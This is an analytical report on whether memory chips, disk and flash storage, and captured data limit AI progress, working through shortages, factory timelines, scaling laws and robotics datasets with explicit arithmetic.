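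### When new factories open

| Factory | Company | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| M15X, South Korea | SK Hynix | full capacity by the end of 2026 |
| First Yongin factory, South Korea | SK Hynix | starts in 2027 |
| ID1, Idaho | Micron | first wafers in mid-2027 |
| ID2, Idaho | Micron | first wafers in late 2028 |
| DRAM expansion in Japan, flash factory in Singapore | Micron | second half of 2028 |
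| First New York factory | Micron | 2030 |

Micron's dates come from Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). SK Hynix's come from Nam's *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026) and 董's *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's earnings call. After a factory produces its first wafers, it needs more months to reach full production.

Micron expects the industry to ship a little over 20% more DRAM bits in both 2027 and 2028 and does not foresee a date when supply will match demand. SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030. A year earlier, it had predicted tight supply only through 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025). The expected wait has grown from about two years to four, though the older forecast was for HBM and the newer one is for memory in general. Both companies benefit when customers believe such forecasts, because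 customers worried about shortages sign long contracts.

### Are logic wafers next?

Epoch AI expects leading-edge logic to become a more serious limit in the next few years, because new AI chips such as NVIDIA's Rubin use the 3-nanometre process. It estimates that factories worldwide made about 3.8 million wafers in 2025 on the 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes, of which only 1.4 million were 3-nanometre. The four designers used about 10% of the total. If all their wafers had been 3-nanometre, they would have used 27% of the 3-nanometre supply. If their needs doubled and TSMC did not expand, that share would pass half, and they could no longer gain much more supply by outbidding phone makers.

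Evidence from October 2026 still suggested that memory was the limit. Some customers were planning to switch from 12-layer HBM stacks to 8-layer ones. SK Hynix explained that these customers wanted to divide a limited amount of memory among more AI chips. That would be pointless if logic were the limit, because they would have no spare logic dies to put beside the extra stacks. The switch also raises the supply of HBM, because shorter stacks are easier to make. At a 98% success rate per layer, 85% of 8-layer stacks work, compared with 78% of 12-layer ones.

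The order in which the limits will come is still uncertain, because SK Hynix has an interest in describing demand as overwhelming and Epoch AI's component data end in 2025. The data also cover only what goes into the chip package, so one can't tell from them whether electricity, networking equipment or buildings limit AI more than any part of the chip does.

### Does a shortage prove that memory lags?

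A shortage means that demand has outgrown supply at current prices, which can happen with any technology. Packaging ran short in 2024 although it had not hit a physical limit, and the shortage eased within months once TSMC had expanded. HBM shipments were growing very fast, according to Epoch AI's bandwidth estimates, but HBM still ran short because demand grew even faster. The HBM market roughly doubled in value in 2025.

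A technology can also lag for years without a shortage. DRAM density fell far behind processors in the decade to 2024, yet DRAM still got cheaper between 2022 and 2025. Micron's revenue in its 2023 financial year didn't cover the cost of making its chips, because the industry had produced too many.

The long-run lag does make a shortage harder to end. At the past decade's rate, density grows about 7% a year, so manufacturers that want to ship 20% more bits need about 12% more wafers:

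1.20 ÷ 1.07 = 1.12

When density was growing much faster, manufacturers could have met the same demand by upgrading their existing factories. Now they need new buildings, which take years to complete. The sudden rise in demand started the shortage, and slow progress in density is one reason it is lasting so long.

### A normal cycle or a lasting change?

In the previous memory boom, server DRAM peaked in 2018 at about $1 per gigabit, according to Counterpoint, and prices then fell steeply. The same forces are at work now. Gross margins above 80% give every manufacturer a strong reason to expand, several new factories will open within about two years of one another, and phone and computer makers are already buying less. SK Hynix is preparing for a possible glut. 권 and 박 (2026) report in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* that the company is building the shells of its new factories early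 but will open the cleanrooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires.

The main evidence for a lasting change is long-term contracts. Fortune (2026) describes Micron's agreements as five-year take-or-pay deals, in which customers pay for an agreed volume, whether or not they take it, at a price between a floor and a ceiling. By late September 2026, Micron had signed 26 of these deals and expected them to bring in more than 35% of its revenue through 2030. SK Hynix has committed more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028 to 14 customers under long-term agreements. Han (2026) puts the committed share across the industry at up to 70%.

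Demand has also broadened. AI agents do much of their work on ordinary servers, which use standard DRAM, and Counterpoint says this is why ordinary memory revenue grew even faster than HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. SK Hynix expects cloud companies to invest over 60% more in 2027, but DRAM shipments to grow by only about 25%.

These contracts are much stronger evidence than OpenAI's letter of intent, but they don't remove the risk. 鲍 (2026), in *美光电话会*, puts the remaining obligations under Micron's 26 agreements at about $150 billion. Customers have backed these obligations with $32 billion, mostly in cash, which is about 21% of the total. If the market price fell far below the contract floor, a customer might save more by breaking the contract than it would lose in deposits. S&P Global (2026) reports that the minimum payments are legally enforceable, so Micron could sue, but it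 may prefer to renegotiate with a customer it hopes to keep. Most of Micron's expected revenue is also outside these agreements. The customers are largely the same few cloud companies, so a cut in AI spending would affect many contracts at once.

AI will probably keep demand for memory well above its level before 2025, but there could still be another slump if demand falls short of what manufacturers built for. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, describes the old boom-and-bust pattern as giving way only "for now". The contracts will face their first serious test in 2027 and 2028, when the new factories start to deliver.

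## Can storage keep up with the data that sensors and AI systems produce?

Sensors have long been able to produce more data than anyone can store, so operators of large instruments discard most of it and keep a selection. AI developers also choose what to keep. Disks and flash became scarce and expensive in 2026, but AI developers' known storage needs are small compared with the capacity that factories ship.

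### The Large Hadron Collider keeps one event in 40,000

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, sends bunches of protons through one another up to 40 million times a second. Dozens of protons can collide in a single crossing, and CERN puts the total at up to about 1 billion collisions a second. Nearly all repeat processes that physicists already know well, and only about one in a billion produces a Higgs boson.

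The two largest detectors, ATLAS and CMS, each have more than 100 million channels. Reading out every channel at every crossing would produce more than a petabyte (PB, a million GB) a second, according to Physics World's *The large hadron computer*. Most channels register nothing at a given crossing, and the electronics can leave those out. The record of one crossing, which physicists call an event, is then about 1.3 MB, according to an ATLAS physicist in BBC Science Focus' *CERN’s trigger system*. Recording every event would still produce 52 TB a second.

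ATLAS therefore filters its data in two stages, called triggers. According to a CERN fact sheet, the first stage uses custom-made electronics on the detector to check a small part of each event and decide within 2.5 microseconds whether to keep the event, while a buffer holds the full event. The second stage uses software on about 40,000 processor cores to examine the remaining events in detail.

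| Point in the chain | Events a second | Data rate | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proton bunches cross | 40 million | 52 TB/s | all |
| After the electronics | 100,000 | 130 GB/s | 1 in 400 |
| After the software | 1,000 | 1.3 GB/s | 1 in 40,000 |

The fact sheet gives the second stage only 200 microseconds. But 40,000 cores that receive 100,000 events a second can spend 0.4 seconds on each, so the correct unit is probably milliseconds.

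Five hard disks could write the final 1.3 GB a second. ScienceAlert quotes an estimate that keeping all the data would take almost 400 exabytes a year. CERN's whole archive of LHC data reached one exabyte only after more than 15 years of operation, according to Converge Digest's *CERN hits one exabyte milestone as LHC data storage reaches new scale*.

Seagate and Western Digital, the two largest disk makers, shipped 468 EB between them in the third quarter of 2026. To store 400 EB a year, CERN would need about eleven weeks of their combined output annually. Those disks would cost more than $7 billion a year, several times CERN's annual budget. CERN would also need cables to carry the data out of the detector and processors to analyse it. CERN's *LHC TDAQ seminar 2025* (2025), a lecture on data acquisition, calls storing all the possibly relevant data unrealistic and often undesirable.

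More storage and computing let physicists filter less strictly. An older ATLAS page gives the final rate after filtering as 200–400 events a second, and the rate later rose to about 1,000. Storage also lets physicists wait until they have better information before deciding what to keep. At LHCb, a smaller detector, the first stage of filtering sends 120 GB a second to a 40 PB disk buffer, according to LHCb's *Filtering data in real time*. At that rate the buffer holds almost four days of data. LHCb uses the delay to calibrate the detector precisely before the second stage, and its computers can continue filtering when the LHC isn't colliding protons.

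### A telescope that keeps its images and cars that don't

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile has the largest digital camera ever built, with 3,200 megapixels, but does not need to discard any images. It takes about 1,000 a night, or roughly 20 TB, which would fit on half of a 44 TB hard disk. Ten years of raw images should come to about 60 PB. The observatory expects processed images and catalogues to bring the total to around 500 PB, so the data derived from the raw images will take up far more space than the raw images themselves.

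Keeping old images proved useful before the main survey began. On 1 July 2025, another telescope discovered an interstellar comet, only the third object from outside the solar system ever found. Rubin's astronomers then found the comet in test images from 21 June, which added ten days to its recorded path. They could not have written a filter for it on 21 June because they did not yet know it existed.

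Self-driving cars produce data more like the LHC does. A high-definition camera that takes 30 pictures a second at 12 bits per pixel produces about 750 megabits a second, so seven cameras produce 2.4 TB an hour. Video compression reduces this about 150-fold, to the 16 GB an hour used earlier. If a carmaker's customers drive a million such cars for an hour a day, the compressed video would total 5.8 EB a year. Disks to store it would have cost about $120 million at prices before 2026. Sending the video would be harder, because each car would upload 480 GB a month, far more than most mobile contracts allow.

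Carmakers therefore use triggers too. In a 2021 talk, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described 221 triggers. Each made customers' cars save and send a short clip in a particular situation, such as when the radar and cameras gave conflicting readings, and the cars discarded the rest.

### What a filter can miss

Designers can only write a trigger for something they have thought of. The theoretical physicist Matt Strassler (2011) defends the LHC's triggers on the whole, because a typical collision can't reveal anything new, but had also spent "quite a bit of time worrying" about them. In 2006 Strassler and Kathryn Zurek worked on theories in which new particles travel some way through the detector before they decay. Triggers designed for ordinary particles could reject such events.

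Experiments keep a tiny random sample of events as a check on the triggers. It works for common mistakes but not for rare discoveries. Suppose an experiment saves 10 of its 40 million events a second at random, or one in 4 million. If an unknown process occurs 1,000 times a year, the chance that the sample contains even one case is

1,000 ÷ 4,000,000 = 1 in 4,000 a year

The damage from a bad filter depends on whether the event it missed will happen again. Physicists who think of a new trigger can install it and run the collider for another year. A carmaker can also write a new trigger and wait, although a rare type of accident may take years to recur. Astronomers can't collect new data on a comet that has left the solar system, because it won't come back.

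It also depends on what the recording cost. A simple rule is to keep a recording if

chance that someone will need it × cost of getting it again > cost of storing it

Storing an hour of seven-camera video costs about 30 cents in disk space, or perhaps $1 with a backup copy and a few years of electricity. If a test car and its driver cost $50 an hour, storing the video pays off when the chance of needing it exceeds 2%. A company that pays people to drive should therefore keep nearly everything. Video from customers' cars costs almost nothing to capture, and most of it resembles video the carmaker already has, so it is usually not worth keeping.

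The hard part is estimating the chance that data will be used in the future. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, began to archive web pages in 2008, long before anyone trained large language models. In 2020 its archive supplied most of the text for OpenAI's GPT-3. An estimate of the archive's value in 2008, based on its known uses, would probably have been far too low.

### The Decadal Plan and its 45 trillion sensors

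The American chip industry applied the same concern to the whole world in 2020, in the Semiconductor Research Corporation and Semiconductor Industry Association's *Interim Report for the Decadal Plan for Semiconductors*. It made three forecasts about the mismatch between sensing, storage and communication:

- By 2032 there would be about 45 trillion sensors, producing more than a million zettabytes (ZB) a year.
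- By 2040 the world would store between 10²⁴ and 10²⁸ bits, and storing them on silicon chips could take more silicon than the world can supply.
- Around 2022 the world's stored data would outgrow its communication capacity. Sending all of it once took less than a year in 2020 and would take at least 20 years in 2040.

The sensor forecast implies an implausible amount of data from each sensor. A million zettabytes is 10²⁷ bytes, or 8 × 10²⁷ bits, and a year has 31.5 million seconds:

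8 × 10²⁷ ÷ 31.5 million ÷ 45 trillion = 5.6 million bits a second

Every sensor would have to continuously produce as much data as a high-definition film stream, and there would be about 5,000 sensors for each person on Earth. Most sensors measure something simple, such as temperature or pressure, and one that saves a four-byte reading every second produces 32 bits a second. The number of sensors also looks far too high, because the industry sells tens of billions a year and would have to sell about a hundred times as many.

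IDC's estimates of the data the world creates give a similar impression. If that amount kept growing at the 23% a year IDC forecast for 2020 to 2025, it would reach roughly 770 ZB in 2032, less than a thousandth of the Decadal Plan's figure. The two figures aren't quite comparable because IDC counts data that a device has captured, while the Decadal Plan seems to count everything a sensor could put out.

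The Semiconductor Research Corporation and Semiconductor Industry Association set a goal of reducing sensor data 100,000-fold before it is sent on. They based the ratio on the human brain, where by their figures the senses take in 8.75 million bits a second but only about 100 reach consciousness. ATLAS already achieves a reduction of more than 700,000-fold, from a petabyte a second to 1.3 GB a second. However, its physicists know what they are looking for, while a general-purpose camera has no such criterion for choosing what to keep. Even if every sensor met the goal, the forecast output would still be 10 ZB a year, about five times the capacity that Seagate and Western Digital now ship.

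The storage forecast contains a slip. It uses 1 picogram (10⁻¹² grams) as the weight of silicon per bit in flash chips that can't shrink any further, and works out the silicon for 10²⁶ bits:

10²⁶ × 10⁻¹² grams = 10¹⁴ grams = 10¹¹ kilograms

The published result of about 10¹⁰ kilograms is roughly right, because two errors nearly cancel. One made the total ten times too low, and the other was a weight per bit that was too high. A square millimetre of a standard wafer weighs about 1.8 milligrams, and the densest flash chips now store more than 20 billion bits on it by stacking their cells in layers, which works out to 0.09 picograms per bit.

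This would still be out of reach, because the world's wafer makers produce only about 14 million kilograms a year. The forecast therefore depends on whether anyone will want to store 10²⁶ bits, or 12,500 ZB. IDC estimates that installed storage was about 6.7 ZB in 2020, so it would have to grow 46% a year for twenty years to reach that. At the 19% IDC forecast, it would reach roughly 220 ZB in 2040, close to the bottom of the Decadal Plan's range. Most of that would probably be on magnetic disks, which use very little silicon.

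The communication forecast is harder to check, but nothing obvious changed in 2022. In Hilbert and López's inventory, two-way telecommunication grew slightly faster than storage between 1986 and 2007, so the forecast assumed that the trend would change. Nobody needs to send all the world's stored data in a year anyway. Most of it stays in the data centre where it is stored, often next to the computers that use it.

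The Decadal Plan also called for the US government to spend another $3.4 billion a year on chip research, and its large forecasts helped make the case. It correctly predicted that demand for memory and storage would exceed supply, which happened within six years. But the shortage was of factory capacity rather than silicon, and it occurred with far less data than the forecasts assumed.

### What AI developers store

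AI developers need lasting storage for what goes into a model, copies of the model and what it produces. The table gives rough sizes. The first three rows use numbers from earlier sections, and the others are based on the assumptions listed in them.

| Data | Example | Space |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 15 trillion tokens at 4 bytes each | 0.06 PB |
| Training video | 300,000 hours of driving with seven cameras | 4.8 PB |
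| Checkpoints | a model with 70 billion weights, saved every 11 minutes for 90 days | 10 PB |
| Conversations | a billion people, 10,000 tokens a day each, for a year | 15 PB |
| Generated video | 275 million clips of one minute | 33 PB |
| KV caches | 100 million conversations of 8,000 tokens at the same time | 130 PB |
| Agents' logs | 500 billion operations a day at 10 kilobytes each, for a year | 1,800 PB |

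Seagate and Western Digital ship about 1.9 million PB a year at their current rate, so the largest item in the table is only a thousandth of their output. Developers also delete much of this data. A laboratory that keeps one checkpoint a day needs less than a hundredth of the space listed in the table.

Disk makers often mention generated video as a new source of demand. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Seagate Is Up 4.7% After Earnings* (2025) quotes Seagate's October 2025 earnings call, where the company said that people had made over 275 million videos with Google's generator in five months, and that a one-minute AI video can be 20,000 times as large as a 1,000-word text file. Such a text file is about 6 kilobytes, so the video would be about 120 megabytes. If all 275 million videos had lasted a minute, they would have filled 33 PB, or 0.02% of what Seagate shipped in that quarter alone. Most were only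 a few seconds long. Generated video would have to grow at least a thousandfold to have much effect on the disk market.

The estimate for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) is the most open-ended. According to 鲍's account of its October 2026 call, Seagate expects billions of agents within ten years, performing hundreds of billions of operations a day. Ten kilobytes is enough for a text record of an operation, but if agents saved a one-megabyte screenshot each time, their logs would take up 180 EB a year, about a tenth of what the two companies ship.

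KV caches are different because they need fast storage as well as space. The cache for 8,000 tokens takes up 1.3 GB in the model used earlier, about 40,000 times as much as the text itself. Saving it for a user's return helps only if loading it takes less than the 0.57 seconds that an H100 needs to recompute it. A flash card that reads 4 GB a second loads the cache in about 0.3 seconds, while a hard disk takes more than 4 seconds. KV caches therefore increase demand for flash but hardly for disks. NVIDIA announced a flash layer for KV caches in January 2026 as part of its Rubin systems.

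These examples are far too small to explain why disks have sold out. Laboratories don't publish the size of their video collections, but even a billion hours of high-definition video would take up only about 2.3 EB. Most of the demand must come from elsewhere. Data centres took 90% of the capacity that Seagate shipped in the third quarter of 2026, but cloud companies also store their customers' photographs, films, backups and business records there, usually in several copies. Seagate describes AI as building on demand from older uses such as video (Mellor, 2026, *Seagate HAMRing customers*).

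AI may also add to demand indirectly, by giving companies a reason to keep data they would once have deleted. According to 鲍, Western Digital used its October call to cite an IDC survey of more than 750 companies that were storing more data, keeping it longer and reusing their archives. Western Digital has a commercial interest in citing such a survey, and neither company has published AI's share of its sales.

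### The disk shortage in figures

The shortage is in nearline drives, the high-capacity hard disks that hold most cloud data. The table shows how much capacity the two largest makers shipped in recent quarters and their revenue per TB, which includes a little income from other products.

| Company and quarter | Capacity shipped | Growth in a year | Revenue per TB | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
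| Seagate, April–June 2026 | 218 EB | 34% | $16.6 | 11% |
| Seagate, July–September 2026 | 220 EB | 21% | $19.2 | 33% |
| Western Digital, July–September 2026 | 248 EB | 22% | $17.7 | 28% |

Between the two Seagate quarters, customers paid 15% more per TB but shipments rose only 1%, so supply is clearly the limit. The figures come from Seagate's *Fiscal Q4 2026 Highlights* (2026), Mellor, ServerNews' *Квартальная выручка Seagate в ЦОД-сегменте подскочила на 63 %* (2026) and the accounts of the October calls.

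Disks were still becoming cheaper to make. Seagate's production cost per TB fell 16%, from about $9.40 in the spring of 2025 to $7.90 a year later, while its gross margin rose from 37% to 52%. The margin passed 57% in the autumn. By then the yearly fall in cost per TB had slowed to about 5%, because the parts Seagate buys from other companies had become more expensive. The higher prices therefore came mainly from scarcity, and to a lesser extent from more expensive parts.

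Customers have also reserved disks further ahead. In October 2025 an analyst in Blocks and Files' *Seagate profits surge as cloud giants snap up HAMR drives* (2025) said that Seagate saw no chance of supply catching up with demand within a year. Seagate reported on its next call, according to a transcript from Equibles, that it had allocated all its nearline capacity for 2026. By July 2026 it had allocated most of its nearline capacity into 2028, and by October some agreements ran to 2030.

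An allocation is a weaker commitment than a sale. 鲍 reports that Seagate has fixed prices and models for 2027 but will only start negotiating those for 2028 in the coming quarters. Western Digital says it has good "visibility" into the orders of its seven largest customers until 2030 or 2031, which is weaker still. Compton's (2026) analyst's note for Morningstar, *Western Digital Earnings*, adds that some of the recent price increases came from uncommitted capacity that the company sold at the going rate. Those prices would be the first to fall in a slump. Western Digital's managers told analysts that price growth could slow after three or four more quarters.

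Storage supply will probably grow by about 25% a year. Seagate expects its nearline shipments to grow at around that rate. Compton notes that Western Digital's growth was below the company's target of at least 25%, but the company expects it to speed up. Both companies plan to increase capacity with denser disks rather than more drives, so growth depends on how well heat-assisted recording works in mass production. Western Digital's first two large customers will finish testing its version in early 2027, one quarter later than the company had promised.

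Shipments can't show how fast demand is growing, because some customers buy less when the price rises. If a price increase of 10% makes them buy 3% less, Western Digital's figures imply that demand at the old price grew by

1.22 × 1.28^0.3 = 1.31, or 31%

The 3% is a guess. If customers cut their purchases in proportion to the price, the figure would be 56%. But large cloud companies can't easily store less from one year to the next, so the true figure is probably closer to 31%. If so, demand grew somewhat faster than supply, and a gap of several percentage points a year was enough to raise prices by nearly a third.

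### Flash ran short too

TrendForce reported in September 2025 that the wait for nearline hard drives had grown from a few weeks to more than a year, and that cloud companies were turning to high-capacity flash drives instead. Flash cost three to five times as much per GB at the time, but it uses less power and space.

The switch from disks to flash moved part of the shortage to the flash market. Flash makers had little spare capacity, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which make much of the world's flash, could earn more by investing in DRAM. TrendForce expected flash prices to rise even faster than DRAM prices in late 2026. Cloud companies that buy flash to avoid the disk shortage are also bidding against AI services that need it for KV caches and can't use disks at all.

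### Has scarce storage slowed AI?

So far, the storage shortage seems to have raised costs much more than it has slowed any work. Seagate and Western Digital had combined revenue of $8.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the previous year's prices, the same disks would have brought in about $6.6 billion, so customers paid about $2 billion extra that quarter, a rate of roughly $8 billion a year. The largest cloud companies can afford that, since they invest several hundred billion dollars a year, mostly in AI.

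For a single project, disks cost very little compared with processors. Disks for the 4.8 PB of driving video in the table cost about $90,000 at the latest prices, or twice that with a backup, while one of NVIDIA's 72-chip cabinets costs around $3 million. A laboratory that can afford to train on the data can also afford to outbid other customers for the disks, and Western Digital's sales of unreserved capacity suggest that disks were available at a high enough price. Even 100 PB would fit on about 2,300 of the largest drives, and Seagate alone ships the equivalent of 5 million such drives in capacity each quarter.

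SK Hynix's customers wanted to spread their limited HBM over as many AI chips as possible, which also suggests that storage was not the bottleneck. If AI companies had lacked disks, more chips would have been of little use to them. Ten per cent more hard disks would have lowered many companies' bills but probably not produced much more AI.

Flash is a less certain case. A service with no room for KV caches has to recompute them, which uses processor time that could have gone to other requests. A shortage of flash can therefore make the shortage of compute slightly worse without anyone noticing a delay. Nobody has published figures showing how often this happens.

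A slowdown could also go unnoticed because it affects data that companies never saved. Higher storage prices discourage companies from keeping recordings without a known use, and nobody can count the models that will be worse in 2030 as a result. As the driving example showed, projects that pay for their own recordings have little reason to delete them, so the loss would mainly affect data collected as a by-product.

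Storage would matter much more if robots became common. According to 鲍, Western Digital reported in October that its customers in Asia working on self-driving wanted more capacity. A robot that records with seven cameras for eight hours fills 128 GB a day, so a million robots would fill 47 EB a year, or 2.5% of what the two companies ship. Ten million would fill 470 EB, as much as supply grows in a year. Their makers would then have to choose which small part of the data to keep, as ATLAS does.

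## Where is captured data, and not compute, the limit?

Data is most clearly the limit in robotics, in parts of biology and in languages with little written text. Developers of the largest language models have so far found enough text to keep up with their compute, partly because the amount they need grows more slowly than compute.

### How much data does more compute call for?

At six operations per weight for each token, as before,

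training compute = 6 × weights × training tokens

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model only by using less text. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the AI laboratory DeepMind trained over 400 models to find the best balance, and concluded that weights and tokens should grow by the same factor. It then tested the rule with Chinchilla, which used about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher but had a quarter of the weights and was trained on four times the text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

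Researchers usually summarise the result as 20 tokens per weight. At that ratio, a model with 70 billion weights needs 1.4 trillion tokens and 5.9 × 10²³ operations. A developer with 100 times as much compute should make both the model and the text ten times larger:

6 × 700 billion × 14 trillion = 5.9 × 10²⁵ operations

Text therefore has to grow only with the square root of compute. If it can't grow at all, extra compute does much less. The formula behind the rule divides a model's prediction error into three parts:

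error = unavoidable part + *A* ÷ weights^α + *B* ÷ tokens^β

The first part exists because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. *A*, *B* and the two exponents are constants fitted to the test runs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is consistent with exponents of about 0.35, and with those numbers the other two parts are equal. Making the model and the text each ten times larger shrinks both parts by 55%. If the model becomes 100 times larger but the text stays the same, only the model's part shrinks, by 80%. The avoidable error, which is the sum of these two parts, then falls by only 40%, and even an infinitely large model could remove no more than half of it.

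### The stock of human text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated for Epoch AI how much text people have put on the public web. In the version they revised in 2024, they started from the size of Google's index:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token = about 440 trillion tokens

They used ranges instead of single values and estimated a median of 510 trillion tokens of web text, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. They judged that only 10–40% of this text was good enough to train on, and that training on it several times could be as useful as having three to five times as much text. Together the two adjustments leave about 400 trillion tokens.

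The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year, while the text on the web grew by at most 10% a year. On those trends, Epoch AI's median estimate was that a single training run would use the whole stock of text in 2028, with an 80% chance of this happening between 2026 and 2032. Many developers train on more text than the Chinchilla rule suggests, because a smaller model takes less compute to run afterwards. Meta trained its 70-billion-weight Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about ten times the suggested amount. If all leading developers trained on five times as many tokens per weight as the rule suggests, a single run would use the whole stock about a year earlier.

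In the first version of the forecast, high-quality text would run out by 2026, as Fortune (2024) reported. The forecast was revised after developers learned to reuse text and to filter ordinary web pages well enough to match books and encyclopedias.

Potter (2026) reports in *How to Train Your Robot* that the biggest models were training on tens of trillions of tokens by October 2026, which roughly fits the 2.4-fold trend. Potter also cites an Epoch AI estimate that training sets have doubled every six months since the early 2010s, but at that rate they would have passed 150 trillion tokens. The stock of text has therefore probably not run out. However, only 10–40% of the 510 trillion tokens, or about 50 to 200 trillion, is distinct, usable text, and the largest training sets may already contain much of it. Outsiders can't check because laboratories rarely publish what they use.

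Some people in the industry think AI models have already used up the available training data. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* quotes Elon Musk's claim that all human data for training had been exhausted, and the phrase "peak data" from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to use private data, replies that nearly all these models learned from the public web. Both views can be right, since a developer can run out of good public text while most text stays private.

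Paying people to write more would be very expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Reading the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure what repeated text is worth. One model with 8.7 billion weights read 44 billion tokens four times. Its error was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size that read 178 billion different tokens once. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula to the results:

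effective text = unique text × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−*r* ÷ 15)))

where *r* is the number of repeats after the first pass.

| Passes over the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| unlimited | 16.0 |

A developer can train on the same text four times and get nearly as much value as from new text. This allows about 16 times as much compute as a single pass, because the model's size and the number of training tokens can both grow fourfold.

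Newer measurements put the limit lower. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared each repeated run with models of the same size that had read only fresh text. A second pass was worth 87–102% as much as fresh text. But at the Chinchilla ratio, the average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after five or six passes. The older formula doesn't reach that point until about 25. About a quarter of the repeated runs they could compare did worse than a single pass over the same text. The older formula can't represent this because it assumes an extra pass never does harm.

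Chai and Xiong's main experiment used models with at most 361 million weights, so it is unclear how well the results apply to models a thousand times larger. In a second experiment, they trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens, and the best number of passes over that text fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to four for one with 2 billion. This suggests that a developer who enlarges a model without finding more text will gain less from repeating it.

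The value of repetition also depends on the kind of training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that more passes over a small dataset can work better than a larger dataset when developers teach an already trained model to reason at length. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) finds that when data is limited, language models that learn to fill in hidden words have an advantage over those that learn to predict the next word. Hiding different words on each pass turns the same sentence into a new exercise.

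The shortage of data is already severe for many languages. Muennighoff and colleagues note that one web collection has only about 100 million tokens of Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian after filtering. The best model for a single pass over that much text has about 7 million weights, and an H100 could do the arithmetic to train it in ten seconds. They found that a larger model and more passes could cut the error by more than half, with the best result at around 7,000 times as much compute. One chip could still do that in less than a day, and using more compute than that makes the error rise again. Developers can partly get around the shortage by training on several languages at once.

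### The 100,000-year data gap

Robots have nothing like the web to learn from. A robot that folds towels needs to learn how to move its motors in response to what its cameras see, and people have never had a reason to record that. The usual way to collect this data is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through the task while a computer records the video and the position of every joint.

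Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap*, an editorial by a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares the two kinds of data by time. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything that a large vision-language model trains on. The figure is easy to reproduce for text alone. Fifteen trillion tokens are about 12 trillion words, which would take 95,000 years to read at 240 words a minute without a break. The largest robot dataset that Goldberg knew of held about one year of data, and its makers had collected it in a little under a year:

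100,000 years of data ÷ 1 year of data per year = 100,000 years

Goldberg didn't mean this as a forecast, and the time needed depends heavily on the collection rate. A company that collects 10,000 hours of data a week would need about 1,700 years, or about eleven if it doubled its rate every year.

The calculation also treats an hour of reading as equal to an hour of movement, but neither hours nor tokens measure how much a model can learn from a recording. The 280,000 hours of driving video in *X-Foresight* became 13.8 trillion tokens, nearly as many as Llama 3 was trained on, so the gap almost disappears when the data is counted in tokens. But those hours are only 32 years of driving, and one frame of video looks much like the next.

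Goldberg considers three ways to close the gap. One of them, simulation, works well for robots that fly or walk but is unreliable for handling objects. An error of less than a millimetre in how a gripper touches a glass can decide whether the glass falls. A 2026 test described in topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* supports this. It compared three physics simulators with real measurements on 14 kinds of task, and none was accurate on all of them. The largest errors were in sudden contact, fast-moving cloth and soft objects.

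YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but Goldberg argues that software can't recover hand movements from a flat picture precisely enough to train robots. Goldberg prefers to put robots to work on narrow jobs, use conventional engineering to make them reliable, and collect data while they earn money. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted 100 million packages.

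Ambi's dataset has 22 times as many hours as the one in Goldberg's own comparison. It closed part of the gap in hours but hasn't produced a general-purpose robot. The data records the same task repeated, at about seven seconds per package, so the shortage must be of variety.

Self-driving cars are further ahead for a related reason. A car can record its driver's steering and braking along with the video, so every hour on the road shows a model how a driver responds to what is around the car. Owners also pay for the cars and drive them in many different places.

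### What developers have collected since

Three months after the editorial, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* announced a dataset of 270,000 hours, growing by 10,000 hours a week, under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". By April 2026, Generalist had half a million hours. In August, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model trained on more than a million hours. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that NVIDIA has built a collection of the same size and released a tenth of it.

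These companies got so far ahead by recording people instead of robots. The table gives examples of each kind of data. Most of the figures are from *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026), and the simulation figure is from *OpenWAM* (2026). Xiaomi describes its own data in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026).

| Dataset | Hours | How it was recorded |
|---|---|---|
| DROID | 350 | 50 people steering robots over a year |
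| AgiBot World | 2,976 | a fleet of 100 robots |
| π0, private | over 10,000 | robots of seven types |
| InternData-A1 | 7,434 | simulated robots |
| Xiaomi, private | over 100,000 | people using handheld grippers |
| Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | 14,228 workers wearing cameras |
| Generalist, private | over 500,000 | people wearing low-cost devices |
| Dyna Robotics, private | over 1,000,000 | first-person video of people |

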